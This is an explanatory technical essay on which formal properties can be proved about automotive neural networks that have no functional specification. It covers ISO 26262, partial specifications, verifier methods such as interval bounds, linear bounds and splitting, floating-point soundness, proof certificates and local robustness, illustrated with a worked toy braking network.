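# Which formal properties can be proved of automotive neural networks that have no functional specification

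## The missing specification and what ISO 26262 recommends

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written condition. Testing examines a finite set of runs, whereas formal verification, according to IEEE's *Formal verification*, covers every possible behaviour of the system, and its guarantees hold as long as the assumptions of the mathematical model do. Industry uses it for chips, operating system kernels and safety-critical programs, which normally come with a written specification of what they should do. The neural networks in modern cars, which find pedestrians in camera images or work out how hard to brake, have no such specification. The question is what engineers can still prove about these networks, and whether such a proof serves the purpose for which ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, recommends formal verification.

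### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function that engineers assemble from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, very often max(0, x), which turns any negative sum into zero. A network that processes camera images can have millions of weights. A toy network for a braking assistant, with two units between its inputs and its output, fits on one line:

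braking request = 5 × (2·max(0, v − g) + max(0, v + g − 1)) m/s²

Here the gap to the vehicle ahead is 100g metres and the closing speed is 20v metres per second, with g and v both between 0 and 1. At a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 16 metres per second, g is 0.2 and v is 0.8. One unit then outputs 0.6 and the other outputs 0, so the requested deceleration is 6 m/s², which is hard braking.

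Perception networks are usually trained by supervised learning. Engineers collect pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as photographs that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and a training program adjusts the network's weights until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The labels specify the desired output only for those photographs. For a new photograph, the weights determine the output, and no document in the project states whether it is correct.

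### How ISO 26262 ties checking to a specification

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. BSI, the British standards body, lists the December 2018 edition as current and under review. Part 1 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when these systems malfunction. The standard does not cover nominal performance, so a detector that works as designed but misses people in fog falls mainly under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

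How much care a developer must take depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Early in a project, the developer's team carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. It lists the events that could injure someone, such as a car following the vehicle ahead too closely on a busy motorway, and judges how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could still avert the injury. Based on these judgements, the team gives each event a safety goal and, where the risk calls for one, an ASIL from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The label QM, for quality management, marks a risk that ordinary quality work can handle, and is not an ASIL. Every requirement derived from a safety goal inherits the goal's level, down to the individual software unit.

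Part 6 deals with software and follows a V-shaped plan of work. On the left side of the V, developers write the software safety requirements, divide the software into an architecture of components, and then design and code the individual units. On the right side, they check the units, then the assembled software, then the complete embedded software. Each check compares a product with an earlier document, so that document must exist. For software units, ISO explicitly requires a specification that describes "the functional behaviour and the internal design" in enough detail to implement the units.

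Ordinary vehicle software can meet that demand, even in mathematical form. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* documents a process in which developers write a unit's requirements in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, as conditions that must hold before a subprogram runs and others that must hold after it. Colleagues review these for correctness and completeness. Programmers then write the body of the subprogram and use the tool GNATprove to prove that it satisfies the conditions. Requirements that do not fit the notation are checked by inspection and testing. The specification also comes first under IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends. The guidance on mathematical techniques in VDE Verlag's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is for software developed from a formal specification of its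 safety requirements.

A trained network breaks this order. According to Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Spanfelner and colleagues (2012) pointed out that the left side of the V assumes that developers have fully specified each component's behaviour and can verify every refinement against its specification. Salay and colleagues argue that a training set cannot substitute for a specification. It is finite and so necessarily incomplete, it is not guaranteed to represent what the camera will meet on the road, and it tends to contain few dangerous situations because they are rare. Training also does not verify the network, since at most it makes the network agree with its training examples. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, add that a specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite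 set of cases, which no list of examples does.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 an engineer could still apply. They weighted each method by the strength of its recommendation, with one point for "recommended" and two for "highly recommended". For a component with no specification but a readable implementation, 50 per cent of the weighted verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods remained. For a component with a specification but an unreadable implementation, the figures were 26 and 97 per cent. A trained pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor a readable implementation, but each score accounts for only one of these problems. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment of which methods apply, and they don't measure how many faults the remaining methods would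 catch.

### Pedestrians and obstacles

Some functions lack a specification only because nobody has written one. But Spanfelner and colleagues, again as reported by Salay and colleagues, argued that perception may resist specification in principle. A car's software has to sort the world into human categories, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples are needed for the rest. A definition of "pedestrian", for instance, should presumably include a cyclist pushing a bicycle and a road worker half hidden behind a van, and each new case requires another clause.

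Salay and Czarnecki write that the requirement "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no complete specification, because it is unclear what full set of conditions makes something a pedestrian. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" can have one, and engineers can program it with some signal processing and range sensors such as lidar and radar, which measure the distance to whatever reflects their signal. Engineers still have to define "obstacle" and decide, for example, whether a plastic bag counts, but they can choose a definition based on size and distance. If they chose a definition of "pedestrian" in the same way, it would leave out somebody who is actually on the road.

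They therefore propose adding to the standard that developers should first assess whether a requirement needs a trained component at all, and should program the function if they can. Sometimes a stricter requirement makes this possible. A car that avoids every obstacle avoids every pedestrian, so a programmed obstacle detector is enough for avoidance. A trained network is still needed when the car cannot help hitting one of two obstacles and the software must choose the one that is not a person, or when the driving plan has to allow for an object that may change direction at will. The proposal also applies to the braking request, whose inputs are measured quantities, so a developer who trains a network for it ought to explain why a formula would not work.

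### Partial specifications

A functional specification states the correct output for every permitted input. A partial specification is a constraint, written in a formal language, that every input-output pair must satisfy but that does not fully determine the output. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers of a trained component write the strongest partial specification they can find, along with requirements on the data set. This recommendation is part of their adaptation of ISO 26262 and is not in the standard.

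The basic form is a pair of conditions. A precondition picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition constrains the output for those inputs. In symbols, a network F meets the specification S if

for every input I: I ⊨ pre_S ⇒ (I, F(I)) ⊨ post_S

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The specification is functional (Salay and Czarnecki's word is "complete") if it permits exactly one output for each legal input, and partial if it permits several for some of them. It must permit at least one, or no network could meet it. For the toy braking network an engineer might write: if the gap is at most 10 metres and the closing speed at least 10 metres per second, the request is at least 3 m/s². That line covers infinitely many situations at once. It would also pass a network that brakes at full force all the time, so an engineer who worries about needless braking has to write another line.

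Sufficient and necessary conditions both fit this form for a network that sorts inputs into yes and no. A condition is sufficient if every input that meets it must get a yes, and necessary if every input that gets a yes must meet it. Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for "pedestrian" is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. It is not necessary, because a pedestrian may be in a wheelchair, have one arm or have their head hidden behind another object. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet (2.4 metres), which is not sufficient because many other things also meet it.

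A network that breaks the sufficient condition has missed a person, while one that breaks the height limit has raised a false alarm. Missed people are the more serious safety problem, but the height limit is much easier to check because a range sensor can measure height. Neither condition is strictly true. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that both are highly likely to hold, a shop-window mannequin has all the required limbs, and the 2017 paper set the height limit at 9 feet. A network proved to obey the rules as written would still get the exceptions wrong.

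An invariant instead constrains how the output responds to changes in the input. Salay and Czarnecki define an equivariant of F as a pair of functions, g on inputs and g′ on outputs, such that F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)) for every input I. For example, if a function lowers the resolution of a picture, a quarter turn of the input produces a quarter turn of the output. If g′ leaves the output unchanged, the condition becomes F(g(I)) = F(I), and g is an invariant. In their example, shifting the whole image one pixel to the right should not alter the output of a pedestrian classifier. Adding falling snow or changing the light level, the season or the clutter in the scene should not alter it either. An engineer can write such conditions without defining "pedestrian", but a network that outputs "no" for every image satisfies all of them.

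The one-pixel shift also shows how easily a formal condition can be too strong. If a one-pixel shift must leave the output unchanged for every image, then so must repeated shifts, including enough of them to move the pedestrian out of the frame. The classifier would then have to give the same output with and without the pedestrian. An engineer has to cap the shift or restrict the images, which amounts to adding a precondition.

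Salay and Czarnecki also mention looser kinds of prior knowledge. The known distribution of people's heights can reveal an unusual data set, but it cannot show that any single output is wrong. Other kinds are an outline that every pedestrian must fit and facts about context, such as that a pedestrian is within some distance of the road and not in a shop window.

### The grounding problem

Unlike conditions about heights and pixel shifts, conditions about arms and legs use terms that are themselves hard to specify. In first-order logic, the sufficient condition for "pedestrian" is that the image contains parts l, l′, t, a, a′ and h such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′) and Head(h) hold, the two legs are distinct, the two arms are distinct, and the parts connect. (The formula as Salay and Czarnecki print it omits the standing posture and does not attach the head to anything.)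 To check the formula on a photograph, which is an array of pixels, somebody must first determine which pixels form a leg. "Leg" is as hard to specify as "pedestrian", and so are "arm", "torso" and "head". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a closely related problem in cognitive science.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest a specification language closer to the sensor data, such as a wire-frame figure of the body with movable joints, and point to Deformable Part Models, which researchers have used for pedestrian detection. Such a model itself needs some training from examples, but they accept it as a specification because a person can examine it and understand which figures it covers. That is reasonable for design work, but it weakens a proof. If the precondition contains a learned model of a leg, the proof relates one learned model to another and cannot reveal an error that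 both models share.

Engineers can avoid the problem by writing conditions only in quantities that need no grounding, such as pixel brightness, a gap in metres, speed, or the network's output values. This limits what they can prove, and it leaves open whether such a limited proof counts under ISO 26262.

### The definition and its rating

Under the 2018 wording of ISO 26262, proving that a network meets one formally written property counts as formal verification, even if no one has specified the network's function. Entry 3.64 of Part 1 defines formal verification as a method to prove the correctness of a system or one of its elements, which may be a single software unit, "against the specification of its function or properties in formal notation". A formal notation is a description technique with completely defined syntax and semantics, such as mathematical formulae. The definition covers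 properties as well as functions, so a specified property is enough. Part 6 supports this reading. It gives robustness against erroneous inputs as an example of a safety-related property, and a note on unit verification counts both functions and properties among the software safety requirements.

The definition does not resolve the difficulty, because a unit's specification must still describe its functional behaviour, and a proved property supplies only part of that description. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, list the lack of a design specification as one reason engineers cannot apply the standard's verification techniques directly to machine learning. They also note that IEC 61508 recommends against artificial intelligence algorithms outright.

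ISO does not press formal verification on anyone, either. Table 7 of Part 6 contains fourteen methods for the verification of a software unit, with a mark for each ASIL: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation for or against. Four of the fourteen give an idea of the weights:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
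| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static analysis based on abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |

ISO 26262 rates formal verification as "recommended" at the two strictest levels and "highly recommended" at none. Developers must choose an appropriate combination of the listed methods, so a supplier can in principle reach ASIL D without a single proof. Requirements-based testing, which is "highly recommended" at every level, also needs written requirements. For a trained network, both testing and proof have to rely on whatever partial specification the developers have written.

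Five kinds of property can be proved without a functional specification. Local robustness requires the network's decision to stay the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Output bounds require the output to stay within set limits whenever the inputs lie within theirs, for example when the gap is short and the closing speed is high. Monotonicity requires that changing one input in a given direction never moves the output the wrong way, so that a shorter gap never lowers the braking request. Invariance to physical transformations requires the decision to stay the same under physical changes such as a slightly turned camera or a darker sky. Consistency with geometry and physics requires outputs to agree with known laws, so that, for example, the height of a detected person in the image fits the distance the network reports.

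## How a property of a network is proved, and what can undermine the proof

A verifier is a program that takes one trained network, with all its weights fixed, and tries to prove a property of it. The task is nearly the same for all five kinds of property. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the statement that the verifier must prove or refute for a network f as

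for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, and proving the property means showing that no counterexample exists. P and Q usually consist of linear inequalities, such as lower and upper bounds on each input. A property that compares two runs of the network, such as monotonicity, needs a formula that contains two copies of the network.

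The toy braking network is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose an engineer wants to rule out needlessly hard braking at moderate distances, because the car behind may not stop in time. The property is that for gaps from 20 to 40 metres and closing speeds from 12 to 16 metres per second, the request never exceeds 6.5 m/s². In the network's units, P is 0.2 ≤ g ≤ 0.4 and 0.6 ≤ v ≤ 0.8, and Q is a request of at most 6.5. Testing every whole-number gap and speed in these ranges would check 105 combinations, but none of the values between them.

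### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces every number in the computation with a range. The lowest value of a difference is the lowest first number minus the highest second number, and the highest value is the reverse. Applied step by step to the braking network, this gives:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Input of the first unit, v − g | 0.2 | 0.6 |
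| Output of the first unit | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Input of the second unit, v + g − 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output of the second unit | 0 | 0.2 |
| Braking request, in m/s² | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The last row comes from 5 × (2 × 0.2 + 0) and 5 × (2 × 0.6 + 0.2). Every request that the permitted inputs can produce lies between these two values. An upper end of 6.5 or less would have proved the property. At 7.0 the engineer can't tell whether the property holds, because the range is an over-approximation and may include requests that no permitted input produces.

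Here the range does contain values that cannot occur. The first unit reaches 0.6 only at a gap of 20 metres, and the second reaches 0.2 only at 40 metres, so no gap produces the sum of the two. Interval arithmetic includes this sum because it does not track that both units read the same gap. In a deep network this loss of information recurs at every layer, so the final range is often too wide to be useful.

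### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps the inputs in the formula. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain it for α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers. A unit that outputs max(0, z) is called a ReLU, and its graph is a line with one bend. If z can only be positive, the unit simply passes z on, and if z can only be negative, the output is always zero. In both cases the formula is exact. The difficulty lies with units whose input z runs from a negative value ℓ to a positive value u. For these, the verifier encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

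α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − ℓ) · (z − ℓ)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through zero and may have any slope α from 0 to 1, so the verifier can choose the slope that gives the best result.

In the braking network the first unit's input is always positive, so its output is exactly v − g. The second unit's input runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so its output is at most 0.5 × (v + g − 1) + 0.1. Putting both into the network's formula gives

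braking request ≤ 12.5v − 7.5g − 2

The right-hand side is largest at the highest closing speed and the shortest gap, where it equals 12.5 × 0.8 − 7.5 × 0.2 − 2 = 6.5. In exact arithmetic this just proves the property, with a margin of zero. That would not count as a success for α,β-CROWN, since Li and colleagues define success as a margin strictly greater than zero. Rounding of intermediate results on a computer might also put the bound slightly above or below 6.5.

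For a network with many layers, the verifier works backwards from the output, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last layer's units. To find an upper bound, it replaces each unit with its upper line where the weight is positive and with its lower line where the weight is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. Terms of opposite sign can cancel, as −10g and +2.5g partly did above. Each unit's lines depend on its ℓ and u, which the verifier finds by applying the same procedure to the part of the network before that unit. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training, which is little enough to repeat many thousands of times.

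### Splitting

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, a method called branch and bound. The natural cases for a ReLU are the two sides of its bend.

If v + g is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero. The request is then 10 × (v − g), which is at most 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6.0.

If v + g is at least 1, the second unit outputs v + g − 1. The request is then 10 × (v − g) + 5 × (v + g − 1) = 15v − 5g − 5, which is at most 12 − 1 − 5 = 6.0.

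The cases cover every permitted input, so the request never exceeds 6.0 m/s² and the property holds. This bound is the tightest possible, because the network requests exactly 6.0 m/s² at a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 16 metres per second. Without the simplification in the second case, interval arithmetic on the two units separately would still give 7.0 there, because it would again combine the shortest gap with the longest.

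A verifier can also split the range of an input. In a rule that Li and colleagues describe, the verifier multiplies the size of each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that input's range, then halves the range with the largest product. The product is 12.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 for the closing speed and 1.5 for the gap, so the verifier would split the speed range at 14 metres per second. New lines for the two halves give bounds of about 5.2 and 6.3 m/s², both below 6.5. Splitting inputs suits a braking function with a few measured inputs. A camera image has thousands of pixels or more, and halving the range of each would produce far too many boxes to check, so for images splitting the units is usually more promising.

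Verification ends in one of three verdicts. The pipeline that Li and colleagues describe first looks for a counterexample by taking many candidate inputs and moving them step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If the limit were 5.5 m/s² instead of 6.5, this search would soon reach the corner at 20 metres and 16 metres per second, where the request is 6.0, and the verdict would be "counterexample". If the search finds nothing, the verifier calculates bounds without splitting, which is enough for many properties. It starts to split only if those bounds are inconclusive. The verdict is "proved" once the bounds settle every remaining case. If the time limit expires first, the verdict is "unknown", and the network may be either safe or faulty.

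A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it reports every true property as proved. Interval arithmetic is sound, but the verdict on the braking network showed that it is incomplete. Splitting on every ReLU makes a verifier complete in principle, but the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### Why the cost grows

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, and in the worst case a verifier must examine them all. The braking network needed two cases instead of four only because its first unit was always active. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method avoids exponential growth in running time on all such problems.

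Reluplex, the verifier developed by Katz and colleagues, is designed to postpone splitting. It searches for a violation of the property by writing the problem as linear equations and inequalities and applying the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving them. During the search, the recorded input and output of a ReLU may temporarily disagree, and the program repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting every unit in one of these networks could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. They often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

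Reluplex proved one of the properties for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits in total, and it ran out of time on the other four. The property limits the score that the network gives to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower than one's own. On eight simple test properties, with four hours for each, Reluplex solved all eight, and none of the five general-purpose solvers solved more than three.

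Verifiers have become much faster since. α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of cases at a time on a graphics processor. But the worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of units, and a pedestrian detector can have far more units than these networks. An engineer who gets "unknown" can allow more time, shrink the set of inputs, or train a network whose units bend less often within the set.

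### From the proved model to the software in the vehicle

So far the proof has treated the network as a formula over the real numbers, but the car runs a program that doesn't calculate with real numbers. ISO 26262 allows a similar difference in ordinary software, where developers may verify a unit on a model instead of in source code if code generation preserves the properties (Part 6, clause 9.4.2, Note 2). For a neural network, code generation covers everything between the trained weights and the chip, including the export to an exchange format, the compiler, the arithmetic library, and often a conversion to lower-precision numbers. Each of these can change the output.

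Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of operations can change the answer. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Single precision rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, so the result is 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The same error occurs in double precision with 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, but reordering it as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

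Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to properties that the verifier MIPVerify had reported as proved. MIPVerify is complete in theory but calculates in floating point. They trained one network on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs, then dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small alteration would change its classification. Next they had MIPVerify produce the altered image that came closest to changing the classification, and added random noise of at most two ten-millionths per pixel. They tested 32 images from each data set with five ways of performing the network's convolutions (sliding weighted sums), and found a real counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest of the five methods, which also has the largest rounding errors,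 accounted for 32 of the 82.

The 82 cases don't show how often a proof fails for an ordinary image, because the researchers deliberately put every image at the limit of what the verifier could prove. They also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones, so its looser bounds kept it from producing the same false proofs. When the researchers designed the network themselves, they found counterexamples to CROWN's proofs too.

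Szász and colleagues separate two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-number formula, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed program computes. They proved that interval bounds are practically sound when the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the program. They also proved that for some sums the program's result can fall outside the interval if the verifier adds the terms in a different order. To test existing tools, they built networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One classified 98.11 per cent of the test digits correctly in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. On one graphics processor, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to cause the change. None of the eight verifiers they tried detected the altered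 behaviour in every network. Networks trained in the usual way do not have such behaviour built in, so the experiment is weak evidence about accidental failures. It matters more to a carmaker that buys a trained network from a supplier and relies on a proof to accept it.

Accidental differences in the order of operations are nevertheless common. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the exchange format that most verifiers read, doesn't prescribe the order, and that its documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence. Software libraries automatically choose among several convolution algorithms, run parts of the sum in parallel and sometimes merge layers to save time. The annual competition for verifiers has to re-run every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The 7th International Verification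 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that numerical details may still change the classification of cases very close to the limit.

How much rounding error matters depends on the margin. The braking network never requests more than 6.0 m/s², and the limit is 6.5. A single-precision operation introduces a relative error of at most about six parts in a hundred million, and the network performs about ten operations, so rounding cannot make up the difference of 0.5 m/s², whatever order the operations run in. An engineer can add this argument to the proof in two lines. In a network with millions of operations, someone has to calculate the possible error, and the result again depends on the implementation. Jia and Rinard warn against proving a slightly stronger property and hoping that the difference covers the rounding error. This method is valid only if someone has shown that the error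 is smaller than the difference.

### Smaller numbers and scaled inputs

Quantisation converts a network's numbers to small integers, usually of eight bits, so that the network runs faster and with fewer resources in a car. The order of additions then no longer affects the result, as long as the numbers stay within range. But the quantised network is a different function from the one the engineer trained, so a proof for the original does not automatically apply to it.

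Rounding can break the limit proved for the braking network or leave it intact, depending on the number of levels. Suppose the software rounds only g and v, to eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1. A gap of 20 metres then becomes g = 1/7 and a closing speed of 16 metres per second becomes v = 6/7. The request is 10 × 5/7, or about 7.1 m/s², which exceeds the proved limit of 6.0. With 256 levels, as in eight-bit numbers, 0.2 and 0.8 are themselves levels, so rounding never pushes an input out of the proved range and the limit still holds. In general, an engineer can widen the input range by half a step on each side and prove the property for the wider range. This accounts for rounded inputs, but rounded weights and intermediate results need their own bounds or a verifier for quantised networks. Cordeiro and colleagues list several such verifiers, which work with integers or individual bits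 instead of real numbers.

Jia and Rinard go further and suggest using rounding to remove calculation errors. If every activation (a unit's output) is a multiple of one step and every weight is a multiple of another, each product of a weight and an activation is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. When that combined step is more than twice as large as any possible calculation error, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. They also discuss solvers that always round their bounds outwards, and solvers that use exact fractions, which are slow and only suitable if the network in the car also uses exact arithmetic.

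Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about its target. They note that a deterministic environment would help greatly, provided the verifier follows that environment's order of operations and rounding rules. A car manufacturer can provide one more easily than most, since it chooses the chip and can freeze the compiler, the library and the number of images per run. The evidence that Note 2 asks for would then concern this one frozen version. Comparing the outputs of the model and the vehicle software on test images helps find conversion mistakes, but it has the same gaps as any other test.

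An error in the code around the network can also undermine the proof. The proof covers g from 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 20 to 40 metres only if the software divides the measured gap by 100. If it divides by 120 instead, a gap of 20 metres enters the network as 0.167, outside the proved range. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between real quantities and the network's input vectors the embedding gap, and propose that engineers write the scaling into the formal specification so that software can translate between the two.

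### Errors in the verifier, and certificates

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires developers to establish confidence in their software tools. They have to consider whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch the malfunction. A verifier only reads the network, so it cannot introduce an error into it, but it can report a false property as proved, and an engineer may then skip a test that would have revealed the fault.

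Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, and an "unknown" verdict leaves nothing to check. A "proved" verdict is harder to trust because it depends on every step of a search that may have had thousands of cases. Reluplex, the program by Katz and colleagues, uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues state that these safeguards increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

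*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving the verifier itself correct as close to infeasible, because mature verifiers are large and complicated programs. The verifier can instead output a certificate, a record of the proof that a much smaller program can check. The verifier's correctness then matters less, because an error in its search either leads to a certificate that fails the check or doesn't affect the proof.

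For linear problems the certificate is a list of multipliers. In each case of the split, a violation would have to satisfy several linear inequalities at once. If the checker can multiply each by a number that is not negative, add them up, and get a statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5, no violation exists. Take the case in which the second unit of the braking network outputs zero. A request of 6.5 or more would require

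- v ≤ 0.8
- −g ≤ −0.2
- 10g − 10v ≤ −6.5

Multiply the three inequalities by 10, 10 and 1 and add them. The left-hand sides cancel to 0 and the right-hand sides give 8 − 2 − 6.5 = −0.5, so the sum is 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. In the other case, the third inequality is 5g − 15v ≤ −11.5, and the multipliers 15, 5 and 1 give the same contradiction. These six multipliers certify the whole proof, together with the fact that v + g is always either at most 1 or at least 1. Mathematicians call such a list a Farkas certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes the inequalities as Ax ≤ b and the multipliers as λ. In this notation, the checker tests that λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

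The checker should do this in exact fractions, since binary floating-point numbers cannot represent even 0.8 exactly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of rational numbers, so that developers need not trust the solver. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the verifier Marabou already produces certificates. Its own checker uses floating point, but other researchers have written a slower, exact one in Imandra, a language in which they could also prove the checker correct. In the same comparison, α,β-CROWN had no certificates, so a developer in 2025 had to choose between one of the fastest verifiers and one that produced certificates. Certificates can also be large, because every final case needs its own multipliers and a hard proof can have tens of thousands of cases.

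A certificate confirms only the statement that the engineer gave to the verifier. If the precondition contradicts itself, for example by requiring a gap of at least 40 metres and at most 20, no input satisfies it, so every property is true. Such mistakes are easy to make. Because verifiers search for violations, engineers have had to write the negation of what they want to prove, and a robustness query for a small image can run to a couple of thousand lines. Cordeiro and colleagues also criticised the common query format, VNN-LIB, for lacking a formal syntax and semantics. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, according to Ladner and colleagues. For Part 8, the programs that write the query and convert the network deserve the same scrutiny as the verifier, because no certificate covers them.

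### Retraining

A proof holds for one set of weights. Engineers retrain a perception network whenever they add images or correct labels, and this changes practically all the weights. If retraining raises the factor 2 in the braking network to 2.2, the request at a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 16 metres per second becomes 6.6 m/s², and the property is false. If the factor rises only to 2.1, the largest request is 6.3 m/s² and the property still holds, but the old certificate fails because the terms no longer cancel. The same split into two cases still proves the property with new multipliers (10.5, 10.5 and 1 in the first case, 15.5, 5.5 and 1 in the second). In a large network the old cases may also help, but they are not guaranteed to suffice.

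Repeating the training with the same data and settings does not guarantee that a proved property will still hold. Cordeiro and colleagues name random starting weights and the order of the examples among the reasons why training runs differ, and cite a study in which the accuracy of the same run varied by 2.9 per cent across platforms. Katz and colleagues found that the property "clear of conflict is never the worst-rated advice if the other aircraft is distant and much slower" was true of one network and false of 35 others from the same collection. This comparison is only suggestive, because the networks covered different situations and were not retrained versions of each other, and the researchers later judged the violations acceptable.

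To repair a network, the training methods that Li and colleagues describe feed counterexamples back into training until the verifier finds no more. Each round changes the weights, so the earlier proofs no longer apply. Engineers therefore have to run all the proofs on the final weights, after quantisation and with the software version that goes into the car.

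## Local robustness

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's decision, or change its output only slightly. To state the property, an engineer needs a data point, such as a photograph labelled "pedestrian", and a perturbation set, which contains the altered versions of that photograph for which the property must hold. The engineer does not have to define "pedestrian", because the label gives the correct answer for one photograph and the property extends that answer to almost identical images.

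According to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, research on verifiers grew rapidly after the discovery in 2014 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool a network. Most of the work since then has addressed robustness and comparatively little has addressed functional correctness, they observe, partly because specifications are so hard to write. They wrote one for a simplified car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. From the width of the road, the largest sensor error and the largest change in the wind, they calculated that the steering command must lie within 1.25 of y − 2x, where x is the current and y the previous reading of the car's position. They then proved that a network of more than 20,000 units meets this requirement, and therefore that the car in their model never leaves the road. Developers of a pedestrian detector have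 no equivalent of the road width from which to calculate a specification, so they rely on robustness instead.

### Three definitions

A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) defines a robustness property as a set of inputs together with a class K. The network has the property if K scores higher than every other class on every input in the set. With ten classes, this is nine linear inequalities, a form the verifiers handle well.

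*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares this definition with others. Let x̂ be the given input, y its label, and ε the largest permitted change. The distance |x − x̂| is usually the largest change in any single pixel or measured quantity. The three main definitions are as follows.

- Classification robustness: for every x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε, the highest score in f(x) is that of y.
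- Bounded output change: for every x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: for every x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·|x − x̂|.

Bounded output change, which Casadio and colleagues call standard robustness, sets one limit δ on the change in output across the whole perturbation set. Lipschitz robustness is stricter because its limit shrinks in proportion to the distance between x and x̂. A network that satisfies it with constant L also satisfies bounded output change with δ = εL, but the reverse is not true.

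Classification robustness neither implies bounded output change nor follows from it. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a blurred handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with a score of 51 per cent. If a slight change to the image lowers that score to 49 per cent and the network now classifies the digit as a 9, classification robustness fails even though the output has hardly changed. If the change instead raises the score for 7 to 91 per cent, classification robustness holds even though the network's confidence has risen sharply for no good reason.

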